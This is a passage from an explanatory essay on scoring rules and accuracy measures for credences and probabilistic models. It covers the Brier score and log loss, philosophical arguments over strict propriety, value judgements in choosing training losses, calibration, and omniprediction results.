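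The theory's best-known conclusion is that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.9 that it will rain and 0.3 that it won't, which add up to 1.2. The table compares her squared errors with those of someone whose credences are 0.8 and 0.2:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Total penalty if it rains | Total penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
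| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Ann would be more accurate with the second pair whatever the weather. A rational person doesn't choose an option when another is better in every case, so she should change her credences. If a person's credences obey the laws of probability, no other credences are guaranteed to be more accurate.

The theorem behind this argument holds for every continuous, strictly proper measure, so a philosopher who only wants to defend the laws of probability doesn't have to choose among them. But Ann has to choose one if she wants to know how to correct her credences. Under the Brier score, she is certain to become more accurate if she moves her credence in rain to anything between 0.776 and 0.806 and sets her credence in dry weather so that the two add up to 1. If she adds up the log losses for the two claims instead, the range is 0.794 to 0.827. Moving to 0.82 is therefore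 certain to improve her log loss, but it could improve or worsen her Brier score, depending on the weather.

The argument fails for absolute error, perhaps the most obvious measure of closeness. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, gives the example of drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Someone with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total absolute error of 4/3, while someone with a credence of 0 in each has a total of 1. By this measure, it is better to be certain that each colour won't come up, even though one of them must. Defenders of epistemic utility theory need a reason to reject absolute error that doesn't assume the laws of probability, and Levinstein considers this a particularly difficult problem.

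### Premises that lead to the Brier score

The philosopher James Joyce began the modern debate in 1998 with a list of conditions on measures of inaccuracy. One condition is that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either. For example, suppose two claims are both true. Credences of 0.8 and 0.4 have a Brier score of 0.40, as do credences of 0.4 and 0.8, while credences of 0.6 in both claims have a better score of 0.32. Under absolute error, all three sets score 0.8, so the condition rules out absolute error as a measure of inaccuracy.

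Joyce defended the condition by saying that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, a survey by Richard Pettigrew, reports Patrick Maher's objection that this remark supports only a weaker condition. It gives a reason to think a compromise is at least as accurate as the extremes, but no reason to think it is more accurate. Absolute error satisfies the weaker condition, and Maher proved that Joyce's argument fails when inaccuracy is measured by absolute error.

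Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) tried to narrow the choice to a single kind of measure. They describe three dilemmas that a person trying to minimise inaccuracy could face, and prove that only quadratic measures, such as the Brier score, avoid them. One of their premises is that inaccuracy depends on the straight-line distance between a person's credences and the truth, with each claim as a separate dimension. Pettigrew wrote in a later survey that he and Leitgeb gave no reason to prefer this distance to the "city block" distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension. Their other premises lead to absolute error if city block distance is used instead.

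Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia also derived the Brier score, from two main premises. Inaccuracy must depend on the difference between each credence and the truth, and a measure of the distance between two people's credences, built in the same way, must be sensitive to whether they rank the claims in the same order. The survey questions why inaccuracy should depend on differences rather than ratios. Ratios would allow a measure that adds up −ln c for the true claims, where c is the credence in each, and ignores the false ones. This resembles log loss, but a person can get a perfect score by being certain of everything, including contradictory claims. Ordinary log loss avoids the problem only because the forecaster's probabilities have to sum to one.

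These arguments don't refer to anyone's practical needs, so they aren't disguised arguments for helping one group of users. But each derives squared error from an assumption about distance, and someone who doesn't already think of accuracy that way has little reason to accept the assumption.

### Premises that lead only to strict propriety

Frank Ramsey wrote that if a person is going to have the same credence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, it is generally best for that credence to equal the proportion that are. Robert Williams and Pettigrew turn this into a test for measures of inaccuracy. If two of three claims are true and a person must give all three the same credence, the most accurate credence has to be 2/3. Absolute error fails the test because the total error for a credence of c is 2(1 − c) + c, which is lowest when c is 1. Williams and Pettigrew also assume that inaccuracy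 changes continuously with credence and is the sum of separate scores for each claim. The measures that meet these conditions are exactly the strictly proper ones. These include both the Brier score and log loss, so the result doesn't settle which of the two to use.

Joyce gave a different argument in 2009, which starts from the premise that any set of probabilities could be the true chances of something. A person who learned those chances and nothing else should adopt them as credences, so under a reasonable measure of accuracy, no other set of credences can score at least as well in every possible outcome. A similar argument supports strict propriety, because a person shouldn't expect other credences to do as well as the only ones the evidence allows. The survey reports Alan Hájek's objection that claims about the chances themselves may have no chances, and adds that the same could be true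 of claims in ethics or mathematics. The objection matters less for a model that forecasts rain or the next token, because the source of its data has frequencies that the model can match.

Gabrielle Kerbel, developing an idea of Sophie Horowitz's, derives a strictly proper score from guesses. Imagine a spinner with a known chance x of landing on red. Someone with a credence of c in rain has to guess either that it will rain or that the spinner will land on red, and gets one point for being right. She guesses rain if c is above x. If x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, her expected score is:

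1 − (1 − c)²/2 if it rains

1/2 − c²/2 if it stays dry

Apart from its scale and direction, this is the Brier score. Kerbel's method replaces practical decisions with guesses that involve no money, umbrellas or illnesses, but someone still has to choose which guesses to include. The resulting measure of accuracy is still connected to use, because x has the same role as a decision threshold. Spreading x evenly gives every threshold the same weight. If most of the spinners had chances close to 0 or 1, the result would be more like log loss.

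### How much depends on the exponent

The square in the Brier score matters more to these arguments than one might expect. Norton (2021), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, replaces it with other powers. If there are three possible outcomes and a person has the same credence c in each, the total penalty with exponent n is (1 − c)ⁿ + 2cⁿ, whichever outcome occurs. The table shows the credence with the lowest penalty:

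| Exponent | Best credence in each outcome | Sum of the three credences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 1.99 | 0.332 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 2.01 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 1.243 |

Only an exponent of 2 leads to credences that add up to 1. With 28 outcomes and an exponent of 4, the best credence in each is 1/4, so they add up to 7. Yet all these measures reward higher credences in truths and lower credences in falsehoods. Norton concludes that "accuracy alone gives very little" and that the proofs depend mostly on the choice of rule. He also criticises another of Joyce's conditions, a kind of symmetry, because it excludes every exponent except 2 and he sees no independent reason for it.

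Norton calls the arguments circular because theorists choose the rules that favour probabilities and then use them to show that credences should be probabilities. He adds that no proof can avoid this, since its premises must be at least as strong as its conclusion. But that is true of every valid argument, and such an argument can still be useful if its premises have independent support. Norton's calculations are a stronger objection, because they show that a small change to the premises can make the conclusion fail.

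Norton has no objection to strictly proper rules when the forecasts are already meant to be probabilities, as a language model's are, so the circularity doesn't undermine the use of strictly proper losses in training. But his calculations count against the claim that an engineer who chooses the Brier score is only measuring accuracy.

In *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, Daoust and Côté-Bouchard (2023) argue that someone who values only accuracy has no reason to insist on strict propriety. They compare scoring rules to ways of marking exams. A teacher who gives no points for a wrong answer encourages students to guess. Another teacher might take points off to discourage guessing, which might be better if the students are trainee doctors. Both teachers want accurate answers, but each also has a view about risk.

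Daoust and Côté-Bouchard propose a "liberal" rule with an exponent of 3/2 and a "conservative" one with an exponent of 3. If the chance of an event is 0.7, the best credence is about 0.84 under the liberal rule and 0.60 under the conservative one. Joyce would reject both rules because a person who knows the chance would expect to score best under them with a credence that differs from it. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that this objection depends on valuing coherence or self-trust in addition to accuracy.

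They make a similar reply to an earlier version of Pettigrew's argument from calibration. Bonnie and Clyde have two mushrooms, and only the first is safe to eat. Bonnie has a credence of 0.5 that each is safe, so she is calibrated. Clyde's credences are 0.9 and 0.2, so he isn't calibrated, but he is much more accurate, with a total Brier score of 0.05 against Bonnie's 0.5. So if calibration matters for its own sake, something other than accuracy matters too.

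One argument for strict propriety is that forecasts made under other rules can mislead the people who use them. A person who should act only if the chance is above 0.75 would be wrong to act on the liberal rule's 0.84. Someone who knew the rule could convert 0.84 back to 0.7, but most users wouldn't know to do this. This is a good reason to prefer a strictly proper loss, but it depends on what the forecasts are for.

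Intuitions about accuracy don't settle the matter either. Suppose three events all happen. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gave 1, 1 and 0.1. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, who discuss this example, find the second forecaster more accurate, although the first has the better total Brier score (0.77 against 0.81, where lower is better). The first also does better on log loss, but the second does better on the spherical score (2.11 against 2.09, where higher is better). Someone who shares their intuition can therefore choose the spherical score, which is also strictly proper.

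Graham Oddie thinks accuracy leaves out how close a wrong answer is to the right one. The flag of Suriname has one star. Someone who is certain it has two seems closer to the truth than someone who is evenly divided between two and three, but the Brier score penalises the first person more, 2 against 1.5. A loss that compares cumulative probabilities reverses the ranking, 1 against 1.25, and is also strictly proper. Using this loss requires someone to decide which wrong answers are nearly right, which is easy for numbers of stars but harder for the tokens in a language model's vocabulary. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson also deny that accuracy alone makes beliefs valuable, arguing from how science progresses.

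### Weighing one truth against another

Some subjects matter more than others, and a measure of accuracy can allow for this by giving more weight to errors about physics than to errors about the history of someone's lawn. The measure remains strictly proper as long as the weights are fixed. Levinstein points out that importance can also depend on what turns out to be true. Lyndon Johnson nearly lost a US Senate election, and losing would have ended his career. Details of his early life are worth knowing because he won and later became president, but few people would have had reason to care about them if he had lost.

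Suppose a historian thinks Johnson was equally likely to win or lose. She also thinks the chance that he was ambitious as a boy is 0.8 if he won and 0.2 if he lost, so her overall credence that he was ambitious is 0.5. If an error about his boyhood matters nine times as much in the case where he won, the credence with the lowest expected Brier penalty is:

(9 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1) / (9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.74

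The measure rewards her for a credence that her evidence doesn't support. Levinstein proves that every smooth measure has this problem if it multiplies separate strictly proper scores by weights that vary in this way and adds up the results.

A grader could restore propriety by converting the historian's credence before scoring it, so that a report of 0.5 counts as 0.74. The right conversion depends on how closely she connects ambition with winning, so the grader could ask her for the probabilities of all four combinations and calculate the 0.74 from those. An honest report would then have the lowest expected penalty, and adding a small ordinary Brier penalty for the four probabilities would ensure that no other report tied with it.

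This solution gives up additivity, because the score for one credence now depends on the others. Levinstein considers giving it up but doubts that the value of being right about Johnson's birthplace depends on what else a person believes. Pettigrew's *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (2022) strengthens the accuracy arguments so that they no longer assume additivity. The theory can therefore allow importance to vary, but the factor of nine still comes from a judgement about which facts are worth knowing.

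Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, argue that even giving every claim equal weight expresses a value judgement. In their example, Alison doubts that most chemical elements are metals but strongly believes that President Taft had a handlebar moustache. Bill has the opposite opinions. Both claims are true, so Alison is more accurate about Taft and Bill is more accurate about chemistry. To say who is more accurate overall, we have to decide how much each claim matters, and counting them equally is one such decision.

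Counting how many claims each person is closer on doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three claims are all true:

| | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alison | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bill | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Carole | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Bill is closer to the truth than Alison on two claims, Carole is closer than Bill on two, and Alison is closer than Carole on two, so the ranking goes in a circle. Adding up squared errors avoids this and puts Bill first. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that sums of squared errors violate an axiom of decision theory, which says that if one option is better than another, mixing each with the same third option should not reverse their order. They find a case in which averaging each of two people's credences with a third person's reverses which of the two scores better. This objection is less persuasive, because averaging two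 people's credences produces a new state of belief, while the axiom is about having some chance of getting each option.

Pettigrew says that each person may adopt any continuous, additive and strictly proper measure as their own. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think this gives up the claim that accuracy is independent of anyone's preferences. Their argument about weights applies directly to training, where engineers average the loss over examples. Even for a single forecast, the idea of accuracy doesn't determine how to balance errors. It implies that a 0.8 forecast of rain is better than a 0.7 forecast if it rains and worse if it doesn't, but it doesn't determine by how much. Requiring strict propriety narrows the options but still allows any positive weights on decision thresholds.

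### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Even if every measure of accuracy treats some errors as worse than others, the ranking might come from a technical preference rather than a view about what is good for people. A similar question arose in a debate about scientists. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought that people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

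How probable a hypothesis must be before a scientist should accept it depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. For example, if accepting a false hypothesis is 99 times as bad as failing to accept a true one, a scientist should accept a hypothesis only if its probability is above 0.99.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A hypothesis may be relevant to many decisions, and a mistake can be harmless in one and disastrous in another, so there is no single level of harm for the scientist to consider. The storm forecaster in the earlier example did what Jeffrey recommends by stating a probability of 0.4 and leaving the fishermen and restaurant owners to apply their own thresholds.

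Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.7 is the right probability. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 70% confident of rain is different from accepting a claim about how confident one should be. This seems right for people reporting their own credences. Strict propriety also supports Jeffrey's position, because a forecaster who wants the best expected score will report the same credence under any strictly proper rule.

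Training with a loss produces the model's probability, so the model has no credence beforehand for the loss to reveal. In the simulation by Elliott and colleagues, a model fitted with log loss gave an event a probability of 0.77, while the same kind of model fitted to the same data with the spherical score gave it 0.71. A scientist who wants only to report the model's probability has to choose between them.

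Calibrating the model against past cases can make its probabilities more accurate. If events given a probability of 0.77 happened 65% of the time, the scientist can report 0.65 instead. But calibration doesn't remove the choice between scoring rules in the clinic example, where log loss selected a model that identified some patients who were certain to be healthy and the Brier score selected one that identified a high-risk group. Both models' probabilities already matched the true rates for their groups, so calibration would not change them.

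Jeffrey's scientist could also try to do without a loss. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each model as the data come in, without using a penalty for errors. Suppose a statistician starts undecided between the two clinic models. Each new patient raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first model by an average of 0.0086, the difference between the two models' log losses. After 100,000 patients, the statistician will almost certainly be convinced of the first model, which is also the one they would have chosen using log loss.

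A defender of log loss could therefore reasonably attribute the preference for the first model to the evidence, and not to anyone's values, if one of the models gave the right probabilities for patients with every combination of the two features. Neither does, and a statistician who has considered only these two models can't use Bayes' rule to conclude that both are wrong. Jeffrey's reply works for someone who takes every possibility into account, but the maker of a limited model has to decide which possibilities to leave out.

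### Carrying the argument to machine learning

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no personal interests could produce a value-free algorithm for real-world use. Any finite set of data is consistent with more than one conclusion, so a learning algorithm needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Johnson argues that choosing these assumptions brings in values. Johnson also argues that debates about the fairness of software for predicting reoffending are versions of older arguments about values in science.

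One of those arguments is Rudner's. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg recounts Johnson's example of software that detects human shapes. People might accept frequent mistakes if the software turns on an office light, but not if it helps a car avoid pedestrians. Koray Karaca made a related argument in 2021 about models that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. The data don't determine a single best model, so the makers have to decide how serious each kind of mistake is, and Karaca holds that this requires social value judgements. Justin Biddle argued in 2022 that the makers of software for predicting reoffending face trade-offs throughout its development, and that their choices reflect values.

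These arguments apply most clearly to a model that outputs a yes or no, because its makers have to choose a threshold. If a model outputs probabilities, its users choose the threshold instead. Extending the arguments to such a model requires both Schervish's theorem, which shows that the model's loss weights the errors at all thresholds, and the fact that the model is too limited to avoid every error.

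Johnson also draws on Helen Longino's argument that values that promote truth can't be cleanly separated from social or political values. Scientists often prefer theories that agree with accepted ones, and this seemingly pure scientific preference helps to keep women invisible if the accepted theories ignore them. Johnson's own example is a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that hadn't allowed for differences in how men and women metabolise it. Treating the male body as standard made the research simpler, but women took doses that were too high. Minimising an average training loss can cause similar harm. If nine in ten patients in the data are men, a model with limited capacity may reduce the average loss by becoming more accurate for men and less accurate for women.

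Johnson considers a reply like Jeffrey's, which would keep values out of only the updating of probabilities on a fixed set of evidence. She thinks this step might be value-free, but that machine learning would have implausibly few uses if it were limited to this step.

### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg, in a December 2025 version of the paper, argues that some of these inferences are hasty. The data don't determine which assumptions to make, but that doesn't mean social values do. Machine learning textbooks give many reasons for preferring one method over another that concern finding the truth. Strict propriety is one such reason, because it leads a sufficiently flexible model to the true probabilities regardless of how anyone wants to use them.

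Sterkenburg examines the theory of Bayesian inference, the theory of classification, and then a classic algorithm for recognising handwritten digits. He argues that engineers inevitably make some judgements that depend on social or practical values when they put truth-related reasons into practice, so he doesn't conclude that machine learning is value-free. The clinic example fits this view. There is a good truth-related reason to prefer a strictly proper loss, but it doesn't determine which of the two limited models to use. The engineer could make a value judgement by considering the doctors' needs, but could also follow a convention or toss a coin.

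### Motives, effects and justifications

Sterkenburg uses distinctions from the philosopher Zina Ward to say more exactly what makes a choice value-laden. Values can cause a choice, and a choice can affect things that people value. Values can also be a person's actual reason for a choice, or a reason that would justify it. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing-home company votes for better health benefits for elderly people because it will make him money, but defends the vote as a way to reduce inequality.

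Applied to training, these distinctions separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

| Claim about a loss | What would show that it is true |
|---|---|
| It expresses its maker's values | The maker chose it because of how it ranks errors |
| It has unequal effects | Another available loss would have helped different people |
| Its maker owes a justification | The maker could have foreseen the effects and chosen differently |

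In Flores and colleagues' method for clinical models, medical experts say how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so the resulting loss expresses their values. A student who uses the software's default loss to train a model that predicts hospital deaths may have no view on how the two errors compare. If the hospital uses the model, the loss can still help some patients more than others.

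Ward considers it trivial to call a choice value-laden just because it has effects like these, since almost any scientific choice with practical consequences would qualify. This is a fair objection to the general claim that every loss is value-laden. But the size of the effects and who bears them still matter, and Ward accepts that particular cases are worth studying. Eric Winsberg rejects accounts like Ward's that locate values in people's psychology, so not everyone would agree that the student's lack of an opinion determines whether the loss expresses a value.

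We can ask for a justification of a choice without knowing what the person who made it was thinking. If the student's supervisor knows that another loss would make the model better for patients at low risk and worse for those at high risk, we can expect the supervisor to explain why the hospital should keep the default. Saying that nobody thought about it would explain the choice but not justify it. A good justification might still be technical, such as that both losses led to nearly the same treatment decisions, or that the hospital doesn't yet know how doctors will use the model and log loss limits the regret under many other losses.

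A language model developer's motive for choosing a training loss can also differ from their justification for it. A company might choose cross-entropy because it is easy to compute, and defend it because it covers the full range of what people write. Hardly anyone chooses it to favour rare phrases over avoiding false birthdays. But if developers know it can have this effect, it is reasonable to ask why they accept it. They might answer that they can correct this in later training.

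## Whether values can be added after training

Jeffrey's advice to scientists can be applied to a trained model. A developer who doesn't want to decide which errors matter could train the model with a standard loss to get good probabilities, then let each user decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 3% chance of pneumonia, and the doctor thinks that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, withholding treatment has an expected harm of 0.03 × 99 = 2.97, while treating has an expected harm of 0.97. The doctor should treat, because the patient's risk is above the decision threshold of 1%. Another doctor can use the same model but think a miss is only nine times as bad, in which case the threshold is 10% and that doctor shouldn't treat.

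### Weighting the loss or adjusting the forecast

Engineers often put the costs into the training loss instead, by multiplying the loss for every patient with pneumonia by 99. If the true risk is p, the expected log loss becomes −99p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at:

q = 99p / (99p + 1 − p)

| True risk | Output with the lowest weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.75 |
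| 10% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.99 |

The doctor can now treat whenever the output is above 0.5. But the same formula converts an ordinary model's probabilities into these outputs, so if a model can learn the true risks, applying the costs during training or afterwards gives the same result. If it can't, one might expect training with the doctor's costs to be better, because the model could concentrate on the errors that matter to the doctor.

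Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found the opposite. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs sorted into 10 or 100 classes. In each test, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. They compared networks trained with these weights to networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, whose outputs they adjusted afterwards. The table shows the average weighted loss on new images over five training runs:

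| Class given the extra weight | Weights used in training | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, among 10 classes | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees, among 100 classes | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

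In every case except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower loss than the best of the five weighted runs. The final decisions changed less than the losses. A weighted count of correct classifications rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but was the same to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration.

The networks trained on the weighted loss did worse when scored on that same loss. This couldn't happen if training always found the model with the lowest expected loss, so the results can't come from the two losses ranking errors differently. Something about the weights must have made training less effective.

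### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the results by separating two tasks. A network has to learn which patients are likely to have pneumonia and choose an output based on what it has learned. The weights in the loss lead to the right choice but can reduce the reward for learning.

For example, suppose a network has identified a group of patients with an average risk of 0.5, and could learn to split it into halves with risks of 0.3 and 0.7. The split would lower the group's log loss by 12% but its weighted loss by only 6%, because the outputs that minimise the weighted loss are close to 1 for all these patients anyway.

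This can't be the whole explanation, because a doctor with a threshold of 1% would treat everyone in the group whether or not it was divided. The weighted loss gives more credit than the log loss for distinctions that do affect the doctor's decisions. Dividing a group with an average risk of 1% into halves with risks of 0.2% and 1.8% lowers the weighted loss by 15% but the log loss by only 7%. The weaker reward for separating high-risk patients from each other does harm only if learning to separate them would also have helped the network with borderline cases. That is plausible for a network that learns to read X-rays in many small steps, and Autor and colleagues interpret their theory as describing how the weights distort that process.

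Another possible explanation is that weighting wastes data. When cats have 99 times the weight of each of the nine other classes, those nine together have only 8% of the total weight, so the network learns less from their images. Autor and colleagues doubt a purely statistical explanation, partly because the weighted networks did better than unweighted networks with unadjusted outputs. But unadjusted outputs would do badly however much the network had learned. For a patient with a 3% risk, an output of 0.03 has an expected weighted loss of 10.4, compared with 2.2 for the adjusted output of 0.75.

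Caplin, Martin and Marx, three of the same economists, had already found signs of this problem in *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022). They trained networks to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays. They gave pneumonia 70%, 90% or 99% of the weight, and averaged the predictions of several networks to reduce the effect of chance. The networks produced less useful information when pneumonia's weight was too high, and weights closer to equal were better for almost any reasonable objective.

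Caplin and colleagues found that the networks behaved as if learning had a cost and they stopped when more wasn't worthwhile. The cost needn't correspond to computing time or money. Training software often takes smaller steps, or stops, when the loss is no longer improving much, so changing the loss can change how long a network keeps learning. An engineer might therefore be able to remove part of the effect by changing the software's settings.

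These experiments support adding the costs after training, at least for image recognition with very unequal costs. Autor and colleagues note that earlier studies had mostly found little difference between the two methods. Their own experiments compared different weightings of cross-entropy but didn't test the Brier or spherical score, so they don't show that cross-entropy is the best loss to start from. Ordinary cross-entropy also gives some decision thresholds more weight than others.

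Adjusting a model's outputs can't add information that the model never learned. In the clinic example, the Brier score selected the one-feature model. A doctor who wanted to send home the patients who were certainly healthy couldn't identify them by adjusting that model's outputs.

### What calibration guarantees

Calibration gives every user with a proper loss a limited guarantee that they can't reduce their expected loss by replacing every forecast of one value with another. Suppose a doctor replaces every forecast of 0.3 with 0.4. If the model is calibrated, 30% of the patients given 0.3 are ill, so under any proper loss the expected loss for this group is lowest at 0.3.

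A predictor is calibrated if and only if no re-mapping of its outputs lowers its expected loss under any proper loss. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in 1998, and *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) states it in this form. Users who weigh errors differently can therefore all use a calibrated forecast without adjusting it.

But a calibrated forecast can be useless for telling patients apart. If 3% of patients have pneumonia, a model that gives everyone a risk of 3% is calibrated. The doctor with a threshold of 1% would treat everyone, at an average loss of 0.97 per patient. This is the best the doctor can do with that model, but a model that identified exactly who had pneumonia would reduce the loss to zero. The guarantee is only that the forecasts do at least as well as any re-mapped version of them, and no re-mapping can separate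 two patients who got the same forecast.

The guarantee can also fail if the calibration is only approximate. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.49 whenever an event is going to happen and 0.51 whenever it isn't, and the event happens half the time. Moving every forecast by 0.01, to 0.5, would make the model perfectly calibrated. Yet a user with a threshold of 0.5 would make the wrong decision every time, and could make the right one every time by swapping the two forecasts.

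Gopalan and colleagues prove that adding a little random noise to the forecasts restores a weaker guarantee. If the noise is large compared with 0.01, the user in this example is wrong only about half the time. The benchmark in their theorem also has noise added to its forecasts before the user re-maps them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the user will do as well as someone who can tell 0.49 from 0.51.

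### One predictor for many losses

Omniprediction extends the guarantee to other models. Parikshit Gopalan and co-workers introduced it in 2022, as a way to train one predictor before anyone knows which losses its users will have. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, define an omnipredictor in terms of a set of losses, a benchmark class of rival models and a tolerance ε. For every loss in the set, it must satisfy:

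average loss after adjustment ≤ average loss of the best benchmark model for that loss + ε

The adjustment converts each forecast into the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability. That means stating the forecast unchanged under a proper loss, or rounding it to 0 or 1 under absolute error. The adjustment needs no new data, so a user can choose a loss without retraining the model.

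The best benchmark model can differ from one loss to another, but the omnipredictor has to do about as well as the best one under every loss. In the clinic example, the model with both features is an omnipredictor relative to the two one-feature models, because it does better than either under every score. If each patient can have only one of the tests, a model that always uses the same test will fall short under one of the two scores, log loss or the Brier score.

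An omnipredictor may therefore have to be more complicated than the models it competes with. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) considers competing models that each calculate a single weighted sum of the features. Different losses can favour different sums, and efficient omnipredictors for yes-or-no events have combined about 1/ε² such models for a tolerance of ε, or roughly 10,000 when ε is 0.01. The paper examines whether one such model could be enough.

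A common way to prove the guarantee is to imagine a second world in which outcomes occur with exactly the probabilities the predictor states. In that world, acting on its forecasts is the best policy for every user. Suppose that, for every loss in the set, the average losses of the predictor and of each benchmark model differ by at most ε between the imagined world and the real one. Then no benchmark model can beat the predictor by more than 2ε in the real world.

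Early methods needed a great deal of data. With one of them, halving the tolerance required about 1,000 times as many examples, compared with about four times as many for a model for a single loss. Okoroafor and colleagues removed nearly all of the need for this extra data, for a very broad range of losses, by replacing full calibration with a weaker condition that is easier to achieve and still protects users at every decision threshold.

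*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that any user's preferences about actions and outcomes can be turned into a proper loss, provided the stakes are bounded. A predictor that does nearly as well as the best one in a benchmark class under every bounded proper loss therefore serves all such users. If the benchmark class isn't too complex, the paper's method needs about as much data as training for a single loss.

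Many earlier methods choose at random among several predictors, so two identical patients can get different forecasts. Gibbs and Tibshirani avoid this, and *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) also studies predictors without randomness.

Omniprediction is practical because it doesn't require learning the true probabilities. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that with no limit on the benchmark class, it becomes as hard as learning them. If there are ten features and the risk can vary with them in any reasonably smooth way, halving the average error in the probabilities can take about 4,000 times as much data.

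### A limit on serving every user

Those results for all bounded proper losses assume that the cases are independent samples from a fixed source. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, October 2026) studies a harder setting, in which a forecaster predicts one event at a time and an adversary can choose the cases and outcomes. It proves that no forecaster can then compete with the benchmark models under every bounded proper loss, even if there are only two benchmark models and both are simple. Over T rounds, the forecaster's total loss can exceed the better model's by at least T/12 on average.

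The proof uses two models whose forecasts always differ by 0.25, and outcomes decided by coin tosses. After each toss, the adversary chooses the next case by repeatedly halving an interval. By the end, some threshold θ lies below the lower model's forecasts for all the events that happened and above its forecasts for all those that didn't. A user with that threshold who followed the lower model would have made every decision correctly, and so would a user with a threshold of θ + 0.25 who followed the higher model. But the forecaster can publish only one number. If it copies the lower model, the first user makes no mistakes, but the second almost never acts, misses nearly every event, and so is wrong in about half the rounds. If it copies the higher model, the second user makes no mistakes, but the first acts almost every time and is wrong about half the time. Because the forecaster can't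 predict the coin tosses, no other forecast does better, and the two users together make at least about half a mistake per round.

The result depends on losses that change abruptly at a threshold, and on being able to choose that threshold after seeing the outcomes. The threshold must also be extremely precise, because after 30 rounds the interval is less than a billionth wide. A fisherman's threshold for staying ashore isn't that precise, and doesn't depend on which days turned out to be stormy.

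Liu and colleagues also prove that a forecaster can do well under a narrower class of losses. A loss is mixable if, roughly speaking, a forecaster can merge several forecasts into one whose loss is no worse than a particular kind of average of theirs, whatever happens. Log loss and the Brier score are both mixable. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, except for the factor of 1/12:

| Losses the forecaster must serve | Growth of the shortfall | After a million rounds |
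|---|---|---|
| Log loss and the Brier score | Doesn't grow with T | Stays below a fixed limit |
| All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| A fixed, finite list of bounded losses | √T | 1,000 |
| All bounded proper losses | At least T/12 | At least 83,000 |

A single algorithm can achieve the first three together. The average shortfall per round then goes to zero, so in the long run a forecaster doesn't have to choose between users who prefer log loss and users who prefer the Brier score. This supports leaving value judgements to the users, although the benchmark may still be weak.

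### Choosing the benchmark and the tolerance

A developer who trains an omnipredictor doesn't have to choose one loss, but still has to choose a benchmark class of models. If every model in the class ignores the feature that identifies healthy patients, a predictor can meet the guarantee without identifying any of them. A larger class gives a stronger guarantee but requires more data and computation. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) uses the fact that moving an omnipredictor towards the true probabilities preserves the guarantee. The developer can therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum and improve on it.

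The tolerance also has different consequences for different users. On a scale from 0 to 1, the doctor's costs are 0.99 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm. The earlier model gives every patient a 3% risk of pneumonia, so this doctor treats everyone, at an average cost of 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097. Perfect knowledge of who is ill would lower that cost to 0, a difference of less than 0.01. This useless model therefore meets a tolerance of 0.01 for this doctor, even against a perfect benchmark.

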